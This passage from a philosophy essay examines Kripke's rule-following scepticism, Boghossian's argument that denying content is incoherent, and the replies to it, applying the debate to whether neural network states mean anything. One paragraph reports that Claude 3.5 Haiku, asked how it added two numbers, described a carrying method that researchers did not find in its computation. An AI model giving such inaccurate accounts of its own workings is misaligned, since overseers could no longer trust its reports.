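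The weights are evidence against this interpretation as well. The waves repeat every 113 steps, so 120 and 7 produce exactly the same values. Anyone who calls the answer 7 an error has to treat the network's central mechanism as a fault. This is consistent, but it makes poor sense of the network. (Relabelling the 113 inputs would produce still other interpretations, and those are harder to exclude.)

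### How language models add

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add without being trained specifically for addition. Lindsey and colleagues traced what happens inside the model when it completes "36+59=". Some features compute the approximate sum. Others compute the last digit, including one that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Together they produce 95. The last-digit feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum, for example when the model predicts the year a journal volume appeared.

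When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. They had found no such procedure in its computation. Burgess remarks that one cannot ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. People can now ask, but the answer is weak evidence about the mechanism. Even if the answer were accurate, the sceptic could question what words like "carry" and "add" mean in it.

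Studies of other models have reported different methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report that three medium-sized models place numbers along a helix and combine them in a way that resembles the clock. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues report what they call a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers and make the answers that fit it more likely. A model of this second kind has no single part that could stand for addition. If it means addition by "+", that must be a fact about how a large collection of parts works together.

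### A quus-like function for a language model

Lindsey and colleagues studied the arithmetic features on all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose that the model answers all 10,000 of these sums correctly. Its answers then fit addition, and they also fit the following function:

x ⊞ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 100

x ⊞ y = 5, otherwise.

Anyone can test this version by asking the network for 168 + 57. But the sceptic can replace 100 with a number larger than any researchers have tried, so some function of this form will fit the results however many tests they run.

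The weights rule these functions out as predictions of the model's answers. Together with the equations of the architecture, the weights fix the probability of every next token for every prompt that fits in the context window (the longest text the model can take in). If someone thinks the model will answer 5 to sums of long numbers, a researcher can run the computation and check. Kripke's sceptic could say that nobody knows how a person would answer if her brain had more room for large numbers, but researchers who have a network's weights know much more about how the network would answer.

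But the weights may rule out addition in the same way. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models sums with longer numbers than those in their training. Accuracy was close to perfect up to the trained length and collapsed beyond it. They also examined six remedies from earlier research, many of which extended the range in which the models did well, but none prevented the collapse. The function f that such a model computes, mistakes included, is neither addition nor anything as simple as quus.

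Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not acquired the rule for addition. They argue that the rule is the same for longer numbers, and that a system that followed it but ran short of memory or precision should get worse gradually. This is good evidence about how the models work, but Kripke's sceptic cannot use it. If there are no facts about which rule anything follows, no experiment can show that a model does not follow the rule for addition. The sceptic claims that someone who knew f completely would still not know whether the wrong answers were errors or whether the model was computing f perfectly.

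A realist can reply that the weights show not only f but also how the network computes it. A network that computed ⊞ would need some part that responds to the size of the numbers and switches the answer to 5. If researchers look for such a switch and there is none, then ⊞ merely fits the test results. Knowing the mechanism might also help to identify errors. If a network's last-digit features work for numbers of any length, but its estimate of the rough size becomes less precise for long ones, one could say with some reason that the network is adding and that the imprecise estimate causes its errors.

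The sceptic will answer that "last digit" is itself a label. Perhaps the feature represents numbers that end in 6 only when they are small, and something else when they are large. This repeats the move from "count" to "quount". The realist can avoid this objection by describing the parts in purely numerical terms, as one can for the modular network, where it is a fact about the weights that certain values follow a cosine. But such a description does not include the concept of error. It includes the blurred estimate and the sharp last digit, both of which contribute to f.

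The realist might add that "it adds, with some interference" is simpler than f. Kripke answers that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses about a fact, but cannot supply the fact if there is none. A deflationist can accept this, because they prefer the simpler description only for being easier to use. A robust realist needs something other than simplicity to make addition the right standard. For the modular network, the researchers' choice of task may be enough. Such a choice is harder to find for Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, which developed as the model learned to predict text that included wrong sums.

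### Ideal conditions

We might get a standard without a designer by idealising, so that a person means by "+" the function she would compute with unlimited time and memory and no lapses of attention. Kripke's sceptic asks how to specify these ideal conditions. If we specify them physically, by supposing that her brain has vast amounts of extra matter, nobody knows what she would say, and she might go mad. If we instead specify them as the conditions in which she can carry out her intention to add, we already assume what she means.

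Boghossian thinks that Kripke dismisses the physical version too quickly. Nobody knows everything that would be true if gases were ideal, but physicists do know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure. But some idealisations are clearly illegitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this does not show that tortoises can overtake hares. Nobody has a general account of which idealisations are acceptable. Boghossian holds that Kripke has to show that the idealisations about addition are illegitimate, and that he has not done so.

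Researchers can test some idealisations on networks. The collapse that Barman and colleagues found depends on the length of the numbers in training, so extra storage alone probably wouldn't remove it. Turning such a model into a perfect adder would require changing its weights, which looks very much like making the tortoise bigger and faster.

Boghossian has his own objection to any theory that uses ideal conditions to explain content. On a dark night, people apply "horse" to some cows, which is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Asking what the whole community would say does not help, since thousands of others would mistake the same cow for a horse. The theory therefore has to describe conditions under which nobody can make a mistake about horses, without mentioning meaning or belief, which it sets out to explain.

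He argues that nobody can do this, because what people take a thing to be depends on what else they believe. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, a different bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He may think so because he believes that magpies look like that, that there are no other birds nearby, or even that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Endlessly many sets of beliefs could lead to the same mistake, and the ideal conditions would have to exclude all of them. Saying in physical terms which states those are would already require a physical account of what makes a state a belief with a certain content, and that account would make the theory of ideal conditions unnecessary.

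This argument is about beliefs, and it applies better to some network states than to others. A first-layer feature that responds to the token "6" depends on very little else, so researchers might be able to state the conditions under which it responds only to that token. A late-layer "Texas" feature may depend on anything in the prompt, including a sentence that makes "Oklahoma" a code word for Texas. Listing the conditions that exclude error for such a feature looks as hopeless as it does for Neil.

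Littlejohn suggests replying that the ideal conditions may exist even if nobody can state them. But Boghossian has an argument that this is not enough. Naturalists think that content depends on natural facts, so they are committed to the claim that two things in the same world cannot differ in content if they are physically alike. Boghossian thinks that a person can fully understand this claim and still deny it, so naturalists have to justify it by stating physical conditions that are sufficient for some content. Littlejohn points out that they could justify it differently, for instance by arguing that thoughts could not otherwise cause what they do. He thinks Boghossian may have shown that naturalism is unsatisfying without showing that it is false.

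This reply is useful to someone who wants to know whether robust content is possible, but much less useful to someone who has to label features. Suppose the suppressing features in the Karpathy case meant either "the answer is known" or "this name is familiar", and which one they meant depends on conditions nobody can state. One label is then correct, but researchers cannot find out which by checking those conditions.

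There could still be facts about content even if every such theory fails. Boghossian considers this the greatest weakness in Kripke's argument, because content might be a basic property that does not consist in dispositions or anything else physical. Kripke calls this suggestion "desperate" and finds it mysterious that a finite state of mind could settle the right answer in infinitely many cases. Boghossian replies that everyone already knew meaning has this feature, and that Kripke gives no independent reason to think it impossible. Ramos-Díaz concludes more boldly that, since people plainly do follow mathematical rules, human reasoning must go beyond anything matter can do. On this view, machines follow rules only in relation to the people who interpret them.

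Boghossian admits that it is hard to see how a basic property of content could cause anything. The difficulty is especially clear in a network, because the weights and the prompt already fix the probability of every answer. If it were a further fact that the network meant addition, that fact could not change any of these probabilities.

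## Boghossian's argument that denying content is incoherent

In *The Status of Content*, Boghossian argues that nobody can coherently hold that nothing means anything. One could conclude this if no fact can make a state mean one thing rather than another. It would answer the question about networks, because no direction would represent Texas, but it would also imply that the word "Texas" does not refer to Texas. Littlejohn points out that if Boghossian is right, Kripke's argument cannot establish its conclusion, even if nobody can find the mistake in it.

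Boghossian argues against someone who denies that anything has content, even her own sentences, rather than someone who denies it only of networks. If the argument works, it shows that something has content, but not that any activation vector does. Several philosophers have found ways for the denier to avoid the charge of incoherence, but most of these commit her to views about truth or language that she may not have expected to need.

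### From thoughts to words

Someone who denies content only to thoughts could still say that her sentence "no belief has content" is meaningful, and so could state her view without difficulty. Boghossian rules this out by assuming that either both thoughts and sentences have content or neither does.

Boghossian defends the assumption in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. Followers of Paul Grice hold that words get their meanings from the thoughts and intentions of the people who use them. Followers of Wilfrid Sellars hold that thinking is a kind of inner speech, so thoughts get their content from language. Boghossian argues that, on either view, a sceptic cannot reject one kind of content and accept the other.

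Wright accepts the assumption for a reason that does not depend on Grice's theory. Words mean what they do by convention, and a convention is more than a regularity in behaviour. Drivers in Britain keep left partly because each expects the others to. If there were no beliefs or intentions, there would be no conventions, and so words would have no meanings.

### Calling every ascription of content false

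Boghossian takes the core of having content to be having a truth condition. He then asks what the denier should say about sentences that ascribe content. Someone who thinks there are no witches will usually say that every sentence of the form "x is a witch" is false. An error theorist about content takes the same line on every sentence that ascribes a truth condition. With its steps spelled out, the argument that Littlejohn summarises runs as follows:

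1. An error theory of content says that every sentence of the form "S has truth condition p" is false.
2. A sentence is false only if it has a truth condition that the world does not meet.
3. So every sentence of the form "S has truth condition p" has a truth condition.
4. If a sentence has a truth condition, then a sentence that ascribes this truth condition to it is true.
5. So some sentences of the form "S has truth condition p" are true, which contradicts 1.

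Let A be the sentence "'Dallas is in Texas' has the truth condition that Dallas is in Texas". The error theorist calls A false. But by the truth schema, A is true if and only if "Dallas is in Texas" has the truth condition that Dallas is in Texas, which gives A itself a truth condition. A sentence that ascribes this truth condition to A should therefore be true, yet the error theorist holds that all such sentences are false. Denying that witches exist does not create this problem, because calling a sentence false does not imply that there are witches.

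### Devitt's replies

Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, replied that the argument attributes to the denier a notion she rejects. Devitt himself believes that thoughts and sentences have content, and he thinks the evidence for this is strong but not conclusive. He objects to the idea that anyone could establish it without evidence.

He compares Boghossian's argument with a much cruder one, which says that anyone who sincerely says "there are no beliefs" must believe it, and so contradicts herself. The step from what she says to what she believes relies on the psychology she wants to replace, so she has no reason to accept it. Paul Churchland, who hoped that neuroscience would replace talk of beliefs, made a similar complaint in 1981. He imagined a believer in vital spirit who argues that anyone without vital spirit would be dead, so nobody could be alive to deny that it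 exists.

According to Devitt, someone who denies content could do without the words "true" and "false". He calls such a person an austere eliminativist. She still asserts that Dallas is in Texas, but she does not call that sentence, or any other, true or false in any sense. (Karl Popper came close to doing this before he learned of Tarski's theory.) She needs another term for criticising sentences, which Devitt writes as "B", for "bad". It might mean "disconfirmed". Her error theory is that every sentence of the form "S has truth condition p" is B. Boghossian's argument does not apply to her, because she never says that anything is false.

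Most deniers want to keep the word "true", at least as a device for endorsing and generalising. Devitt thinks they can, provided that they distinguish robust from deflationary truth. They deny that any sentence has a robust truth condition, and they can put this denial as follows:

Every sentence of the form "S has robust truth condition p" is deflationarily false.

A sentence can be deflationarily false without having a robust truth condition. Calling "S has robust truth condition p" false in this sense only means that S does not have robust truth condition p. The denier already believed that, so she has not contradicted herself.

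Devitt stresses that this version explains very little. On a deflationary view, "S is false" does not describe S, even though it has the same grammatical form as "S is loud". Calling ascriptions of content false therefore cannot explain what is wrong with them, just as "there are no witches" cannot explain what people were doing when they accused their neighbours of witchcraft. To explain that, the denier needs a theory of language that does not use truth conditions.

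### What a denier has to accept

Boghossian answered Devitt in the same volume of the journal with *The Status of Content Revisited*. Devitt and Rey (1991) replied the next year in *Transcending Transcendentalism*. By then the debate concerned three ways of formulating the denial of content.

| Formulation | What it says | Boghossian | Devitt and Rey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error theory | "S has robust truth condition p" is always robustly false | Incoherent, and one way of stating the denial | Incoherent, but no denier need hold it |
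| Deflationary error theory | "S has robust truth condition p" is always deflationarily false | Incoherent, because it leads to content non-factualism | Coherent, and the denier accepts it |
| Content non-factualism | "Has robust truth condition p" does not robustly refer to a property, and "S has robust truth condition p" has no robust truth condition | Incoherent, and every denier has to accept it | Coherent, and every denier has to accept it |

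Both sides reject the robust error theory, since a sentence that is robustly false must have a robust truth condition. They disagree about whether someone who denies content is committed to that theory. Boghossian was puzzled that Devitt called this formulation question-begging, since it was meant to state the denier's own position. Devitt and Rey answer that it is not her position, because someone who thinks that nothing is robustly true need not think that anything is robustly false. A stone, for example, is neither. They are surely right about this, because a person who denies that sentences have a certain kind of truth value would not state her view by giving them one.

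Boghossian conceded that Devitt's criticism of his argument against the deflationary error theory was "strictly correct", but he offered a new argument, which Devitt and Rey call the "a fortiori argument". If no sentence has a robust truth condition, then the sentence "S has robust truth condition p" does not have one either. If no predicate robustly refers to a property, then neither does "has robust truth condition p". These conclusions amount to content non-factualism, so anyone who accepts the deflationary error theory must accept non-factualism too. Devitt and Rey agree, and they also agree that the argument applies to the austere eliminativist if it applies to anyone.

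Boghossian also objected that austerity is necessarily false, because every declarative sentence has at least a deflationary truth condition. Devitt and Rey reply that this assumes there is a satisfactory notion of deflationary truth, which the austere eliminativist denies. She would need a good reason to deny it, since we can introduce a word by stipulating that applying it to one of our own sentences is just asserting that sentence. Paradoxical sentences seem to be the main obstacle to doing this. Devitt and Rey allow that a compelling theory of deflationary truth might show that austerity is incoherent. But few people who deny content reject deflationary truth, so the dispute depends mainly on whether content non-factualism is coherent.

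### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke's book proposes a version of content non-factualism on Wittgenstein's behalf, the "sceptical solution" to the puzzle about "+". On this view, people say that someone means addition by "+" when her answers agree with theirs often enough. In saying so, they accept her as someone they can rely on to add, for instance when she gives them change in a shop, but they do not state a fact about her that explains the agreement.

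Wright considers extending this approach to psychology in general. People would still talk about beliefs and meanings, by the same standards and for the same purposes, but this talk would not describe anything real. He calls this a "concessive" form of eliminative materialism, the view that only material things are real and beliefs are not among them.

The model for such views comes from ethics. In an example Devitt quotes, A. J. Ayer held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing beyond "You stole that money" and adds only the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror might. As Boghossian defines non-factualism, Ayer must say that "wrong" does not refer to a property, and that sentences calling actions wrong do not have truth conditions in virtue of that word. Boghossian thinks the corresponding two claims about content contradict each other.

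### The argument against content non-factualism

Wright and Miraglia (1995), in *A Note on Truth, Deflationism and Irrealism*, both reconstruct the argument. It has roughly these steps:

1. "Has truth condition p" does not refer to a property.
2. "S has truth condition p" does not have a truth condition.
3. A sentence's truth condition and the facts about the world together settle whether the sentence is true.
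4. So, by 1 and 3, there is no fact about which sentences are true, and "true" does not refer to a property.
5. If truth is deflationary, every meaningful declarative sentence has a truth condition.
6. "S has truth condition p" is a meaningful declarative sentence, so by 2 and 5 truth is not deflationary.
7. If truth is not deflationary, "true" refers to a property, which contradicts 4.

The non-factualist is committed to 1 and 2, and Boghossian supplies the rest. He credits Wright with the idea behind 4. A complete list of the real facts would include where Dallas is. But if the list did not include the truth condition of "Dallas is in Texas", it would leave open whether the sentence is true, so facts about truth would not be on the list either.

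The truth schema supports 5. Anyone can put a meaningful declarative sentence into the schema and get a deflationary truth condition for it. The non-factualist therefore needs a more demanding notion of truth to say that some such sentences lack truth conditions. For Boghossian, the distinguishing feature of such a notion is that "true" refers to a real property, which a sentence may lack even when people are right to assert it.

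Ayer's view of ethics avoids this contradiction. The truth of "Dallas is in Texas" does not depend on facts about wrongness, so someone who denies that there are such facts can still regard truth as a real property and say that moral sentences are not candidates for having it. A non-factualist about content cannot so easily regard truth as a real property, because the truth value of every sentence depends partly on its truth conditions.

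### Must "true" refer to anything?

Devitt conceded in passing in 1990 that content non-factualism is contradictory, but a year later he and Rey called the concession careless. Their main objection is to step 7. An atheist who says that nothing is divine does not imply that "divine" refers to a property. In the same way, someone can say that a sentence lacks robust truth without implying that there is a property of robust truth. The non-factualist has to understand the robust notion to reject it, but she does not have to think that it applies to anything.

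Boghossian's view of reference makes the objection harder for him to accept. He holds that, in the deflationary sense, every predicate with the right grammar and a role in the language refers to a property, so anyone who denies that "true" refers must be using a robust notion of reference. Devitt and Rey think this misunderstands deflationary reference. They hold that "wrong" refers to a property if and only if wrongness is a property, and that grammar cannot settle whether it is. On their account, someone can say in purely deflationary terms that "square" refers to a property and "wrong" does not, and can deny in the same terms that "true" refers to one.

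The comparison with "divine" seems logically right, and it removes the contradiction. But it also defeats part of the purpose of non-factualism, since Ayer wanted to contrast moral sentences with the factual sentences of science. If nothing is robustly true, then "water is H₂O" lacks a robust truth condition just as "S has truth condition p" does. Boghossian asks how someone who denies content can then treat semantics as worse off than physics. Devitt and Rey answer that she can talk about the world instead of about sentences, saying that there are electrons and that there are no truth conditions. To explain how sentences about truth conditions differ from sentences about electrons, she also needs her own theory of language.

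Miraglia objects to step 5, which Devitt and Rey accept, that a deflationist must give every meaningful declarative sentence a truth condition. He agrees that every such sentence has one in the trivial sense that comes from the schema. But when non-factualists say that moral sentences lack truth conditions, they mean that there are no moral facts and that moral sentences have a different function in communication. A deflationist can make both claims, so in his view step 5 is true only in a sense of "truth condition" that non-factualists are not using.

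He supports this with a thought experiment about a believer in robust truth who can detect exactly which properties exist. This person finds that nothing is a winged horse and that nothing is wrong. These findings give him no reason to treat sentences about winged horses as false but moral sentences as neither true nor false. To justify the difference, he would have to look at how people use the two kinds of sentence. Miraglia concludes that robust truth gives no special help in separating factual from non-factual talk. *Trascendentalismo, contenido semático y verdad* (Barrio 1996) also argues that Boghossian's reasoning is invalid, and sees no contradiction in applying truth to sentences about meaning and psychology.

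Miraglia's thought experiment is persuasive, but it requires the non-factualist to explain what ascriptions of content do if they don't state facts. This explanation is harder to give for content than for ethics. Wright (2002), in *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be?*, observes that philosophers like Ayer usually appeal to the speaker's state of mind. On their account, an ordinary statement expresses a belief, and a moral remark expresses a feeling. But a belief is a state with content, so a non-factualist about content who explained her view this way would rely on the kind of fact that she says does not exist.

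The sceptical solution may have the same problem, although it does not mention feelings. It describes people who accept someone as an adder and rely on her answers, but it would have to treat this acceptance as only a pattern of behaviour, without saying what the people believe or expect.

### Two senses of "refers to a property"

In his earlier article, Wright agreed with Boghossian that the non-factualist has to say both that "true" does not refer to a property and that it does. But he argued that "refers to a property" means different things in the two claims, so they do not contradict each other.

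He reserves "true" for sentences that represent a real matter of fact, and uses "correct" for sentences that people can properly assert, whether or not they represent anything. A non-factualist about content could then classify the following sentences like this:

- "Dallas is in Texas" is true, because it represents a fact of geography.
- "'Dallas is in Texas' has the truth condition that Dallas is in Texas" is at best correct, because it ascribes content.
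- "'Dallas is in Texas' is true" is also at best correct, because whether it holds depends partly on the content of the quoted sentence.

She can consistently say both that "true" does not refer to a property and that it does. She means by the first that sentences which call something true are at best correct, and by the second that being true takes more than being correct, since some correct sentences are not true.

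To get a contradiction, Boghossian would have to assume that whenever a sentence represents a real matter of fact, it is also a real matter of fact that the sentence represents it. Most people would probably assume this without noticing, but the non-factualist has to reject it, for reasons independent of Boghossian's argument. Whether a sentence represents a fact depends on its content, and she holds that there are no facts about content.

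Wright suggests that Boghossian overlooked the assumption because he took "true" to have only one sense. Boghossian does say in a footnote that a theorist must choose between robust and deflationary truth, and that to accept both would be "merely to pun on the word". He thinks it implausible that correspondence with the world and a device for endorsing sentences are versions of one idea.

Wright agrees that robust and deflationary truth are not versions of one idea, but denies that the non-factualist needs them to be. She needs different truth predicates for different areas of talk. Ayer needs them too, because anyone can apply a deflationary truth predicate to moral sentences, but on his view those sentences are not candidates for a more substantial kind of truth. If "true" could have only one sense, non-factualism about ethics would already be in trouble, and Boghossian would not need a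 special argument about content. Devitt adds that a rule about the ordinary word "true" would not settle the matter, since the denier could state her view with the new words "r-true" and "d-true".

### The price of two kinds of truth

The non-factualist must therefore be a pluralist about truth. Wright considers whether she could keep a single notion of truth and distinguish factual from non-factual sentences in some other way, but he thinks the change would only be verbal. If she calls both kinds of sentence true and then says that only one kind is factual, she still has two notions, "true and factual" and "true but not factual", which play the same roles as "true" and "correct".

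Pluralism has odd results. People ordinarily treat "Dallas is in Texas" and "'Dallas is in Texas' is true" as having the same standing. On Wright's proposal, however, only the first represents a fact. In practice, anyone entitled to assert one may still assert the other, but calling a sentence true no longer reports that it succeeds in representing a fact.

If the non-factualist refuses to separate them in this way, her view threatens to spread from content to everything else. Suppose there is no fact about whether "Dallas is in Texas" is true. If to call the sentence true is just to say that Dallas is in Texas, then there seems to be no fact about whether Dallas is in Texas either. The same reasoning applies to any sentence. Wright reports a suspicion that non-factualism about content must lead to non-factualism about everything and that the result is incoherent, though he finds this hard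 to prove. *Semantic and Global Irrealism*, a thesis on scepticism about meaning, argues that several attempts to stop the spread fail and that no sentence is then substantially true, but it defends this conclusion as coherent and stable.

The non-factualist's own thesis raises a further problem. It is about the kind of content that certain sentences have, so by her standards it can be correct but not true. Wright thinks merely correct opinions would probably lack a certain force, as opinions about what is funny do. Two people can disagree about a joke without either having missed anything. If content non-factualism has the same standing, someone could follow every step of Kripke's argument, reject the conclusion, and not be mistaken about any fact. That is uncomfortable, though not contradictory, for anyone who accepted the view because the argument seemed to prove it.

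### The debt of an alternative semantics

Every way out so far requires the denier to explain language without using content. Devitt thinks this requirement is the real objection to her view. She has to explain what people are doing when they talk, predict what they will say, and distinguish good sentences from bad ones, all without truth conditions. In 1990 he thought nobody had come close to doing this. A theory that did it would make her view easy to state, because it would supply a replacement for "false". Her view is implausible without such a theory, but he insists that it is still coherent.

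By 2002, Wright had come to think the problem was more serious. He argues that someone who calls ordinary psychology massively false has to identify the claims she means, and people identify claims by their content. She also has to explain what makes a claim false, which depends on what the claim says. The truth schema, "'P' is true if and only if P", does not help her, because it holds only on the assumption that "P" says that P.

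Wright allows that a denier might one day produce a substitute for content. Many theories have gaps that their supporters hope future science will fill. But until someone fills this gap, he says, she has no good reason to think that the thesis she wants to assert exists. She must take it on faith that she has a view, and so she cannot rationally accept that view.

Devitt would presumably answer that "Talking is one thing, the folk theory of talking another." People made claims for thousands of years without a theory of what makes something a claim, and the denier can go on talking while she looks for a better theory. This is a fair reply to anyone who tells her to be silent, but it is less effective against Wright, who asks what reason she has, on her own view, to expect that her words will state a thesis according to such a theory.

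Even if Wright is correct, it does not follow that anything has content. Presumably nothing had content before there was life, so the sentence "nothing has content" accurately describes the universe then, though nobody could have asserted it at the time. Someone who asserts it about the present undermines her own assertion, because if it were true, she would not have asserted anything. Saying "nobody is speaking" has a similar problem. This is a good reason not to accept the view. But as Devitt and Rey argue, being unable to imagine a world without truth-conditional semantics does not show that there could not be one.

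Devitt and Rey mention W. V. Quine's behaviourist theory of speech and Churchland's "state space" semantics as attempts to supply the replacement theory that someone who denies content needs. Devitt's own illustration is a verificationist theory, which gives each sentence conditions under which evidence supports it. The denier can then call a sentence "disconfirmed" instead of "false".

Someone who doubts truth-conditional content because nobody has explained reference might well accept this kind of theory, but someone persuaded by Kripke's sceptic cannot. Boghossian notes that the demand for conditions of correct use is the same whether correctness consists in truth or in warrant. If no fact makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, then presumably no fact determines which evidence would support "68 + 57 = 125" either. The claim that nothing means anything is therefore much harder to defend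 than the claim that meaning does not consist in truth conditions.

Wright's minimalism, the option he finds most attractive for a sceptic about psychology, avoids both of Boghossian's arguments. A minimalist accepts that ascriptions of content have truth conditions and that many are literally true. She denies only that their truth consists in fitting facts independent of our practice of ascribing content. Since she doesn't say that the ascriptions are false or that they lack truth conditions, neither contradiction arises. The deflationary reading of "this direction represents Texas" is much the same kind of view.

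Wright thinks minimalism has problems, one of which concerns causes. People explain what someone did by what she believed. If such an explanation is causal, it seems to compete with explanations from physiology and physics. It would then have to describe a real cause or be plainly false, and a minimalist could not treat it as true in some less demanding way.

Wright points out that people also say an audience laughed because a comedian was funny. Comedy is one of the most promising subjects for minimalism, so a minimalist who cannot make sense of causal claims there can hardly do so anywhere. She has to show how "because he was funny" can be a good explanation without adding a cause beyond the physical ones, and she cannot do this simply by reducing being funny to something physical.

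## Denying content to networks only, or treating it as a useful fiction

Global denial is the view that nothing has content, including sentences. A local denial is the view that one particular class of things has no content. Suppose a researcher holds that no internal state of a network has truth conditions. Her view allows English sentences to have content, so she avoids the contradiction that Boghossian finds in global denial. She has to say that the sentence "direction v has the truth condition that Dallas is in Texas" is false, and a sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition. She can accept that this sentence has one because her denial applies only to the internal states of networks.

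She could also say that to call v a representation of Texas is to recommend a way of treating v, not to state a fact. This is as safe as Ayer's view of ethics, since whether "Dallas is in Texas" is true does not depend on what any activation vector means.

Someone who denies content only to networks still needs reasons for doing so, and some of the obvious ones apply to brains and sentences too.

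### A model that denies its own content

Suppose a chatbot prints "None of my internal states has truth conditions." The sentence could be true, because it is about activation patterns and is not itself one, just as the sentence "This card cannot think" is true when printed on a card.

However, if Grice's followers are right that meaning comes from the speaker's thoughts, and the chatbot is the speaker, its sentence means something only if the chatbot has states with content. The sentence would therefore be either false or meaningless. This problem does not arise if the meaning comes from the community of English speakers instead.

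The output is poor evidence in any case. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) accept that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains in full why a model can report experiences of its own. If so, such reports don't show that the model has experiences. The same reasoning applies to denials. People have also written a great deal about machines that merely shuffle symbols, and a model trained on that text could print the denial whether or not it was true.

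### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts and words their intentionality. John Searle and John Haugeland distinguished original intentionality, which Searle called "intrinsic", from derived intentionality. A road sign is about a town only because people use it that way, so its intentionality derives from theirs. A driver's thought about the town doesn't seem to depend on other people in this way, so its intentionality seems to be original. Searle argued in 1980 that a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, and that any meaning in a computer therefore comes from the people who program and use it.

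In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon adapts Haugeland's story about how meaning might first arise. In the story, creatures without language tend to act alike, reward those who conform and punish those who don't. Their customs give tools a proper use, as a screwdriver is for turning screws. Some sounds and marks acquire proper uses in the same way, such as naming things, and this use is roughly their meaning. On such an account, an activation vector that no community has ever used has no meaning of this kind.

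Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast between original and derived intentionality. In one of his examples, the owners of a drinks machine designed for American quarters move it to Panama, where a local coin sets off the same internal state as a quarter. Accepting that coin was an error in the United States but is correct in Panama, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the same is true of human states, with natural selection in place of the owners. If so, people lack original intentionality too, and its absence from networks is no reason to deny content to networks alone.

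Even if a network's internal states have no content, its outputs might have some. A printed book has derived content even though the moving parts of the press have none. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes Lederman and Mahowald's view that a model can produce new text that is "derivatively meaningful", because it copies words from human text and assembles them in ways sensitive to what makes such text intelligible. Other philosophers extend Kripke's account of names to models. They hold that "Texas" in a model's output refers to Texas because the word reached the model from people who used it for Texas, regardless of the model's internal states.

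*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* grants that models write fluent and informative text, but argues that the text has no meaning. Mallory (2023) holds in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a fiction. Both views need an account of what someone is doing when she looks up "Austin" in an atlas to see whether the model was right. On the derived view, she is checking whether a sentence is true, which seems the more natural description.

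Internal states could also acquire derived content. Suppose engineers connected the "Texas" features to a warning light and used the light as a sign that a text was about Texas. Activity in those features would then be about Texas by convention, and could mislead the engineers. But the model produced "Austin" before the convention existed, so this content cannot explain the answer. The robust reading of "this direction represents Texas" requires content that the direction had before the convention.

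### Reasons special to networks

Søgaard uses evidence from translation to answer the objection that language models may be unable to refer to Texas, for example, because they learn from text and never encounter it. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages, without showing the system any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words. He claims only that this supports "weak" reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself. The vectors presumably match because speakers of both languages describe the same world. Someone who denies content only to networks can accept this explanation and reply that sharing a cause doesn't make the vectors about that cause.

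Some philosophers hold that, among language models, only chatbots refer to things, because people give feedback during their training. Søgaard imagines a model so good that the feedback changes none of its weights. The chatbot is then identical to the model it came from, yet on this view only the chatbot refers to anything. He finds this absurd, given how often people copy models. The objection won't persuade anyone who thinks that content depends on history, since such theories imply that identical models with different histories can differ in content.

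Denying content to networks on either of these grounds does not mean denying it to people, who see and touch things and grow up among other speakers. But the denial depends on a contested theory of what content requires.

### Two strategies for debunking

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two general strategies that sceptics use against the idea that language models have minds. Both can also be used to argue against content in internal states.

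Sceptics who use the robustness strategy argue that if a small change to a task makes a model fail, we should doubt that the model understands the task. A tutor should likewise doubt that a student understands arithmetic if the student does well on that tutor's tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have some other cause. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. People also make odd mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". They answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother even when the riddle was changed so that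 the mother had died.

These replies work well against isolated failures, but less well against a systematic one, such as the collapse that Barman and colleagues found on sums longer than those in training. For content, the robustness strategy has a more basic limitation, which is that a wrong answer does not show that a state represents nothing. It may show that the state does not represent what researchers thought it did, or that it represents something incorrectly, which only a state with content can do.

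Sceptics who use the etiological strategy appeal to causes, either how a model was trained or how it computes. Some use these causes to argue that mental states such as beliefs are superfluous, because next-token prediction already explains the output. This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the sceptic's is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually compete. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a next-token task, but one can also describe it as a reasoning task. Similarly, neurons explain human behaviour, and few people think this rules out explaining it by beliefs. The sceptic must therefore either accept the same argument against human minds or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete only in networks.

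They also doubt that the sceptic's explanation is better. "It is just matrix multiplication" fits every possible output and so predicts none in particular, whereas the hypothesis that a model can reason about other people's beliefs predicts success on further tasks. This is a fair answer to the slogan, but interpretability researchers can offer the sceptic something much more informative. A description of which components excite which others predicts that replacing "Texas" with "California" will produce "Sacramento", without needing to mention what any component is about. This gives the sceptic a serious rival explanation, but she still has to say what she would conclude about a brain described in the same detail.

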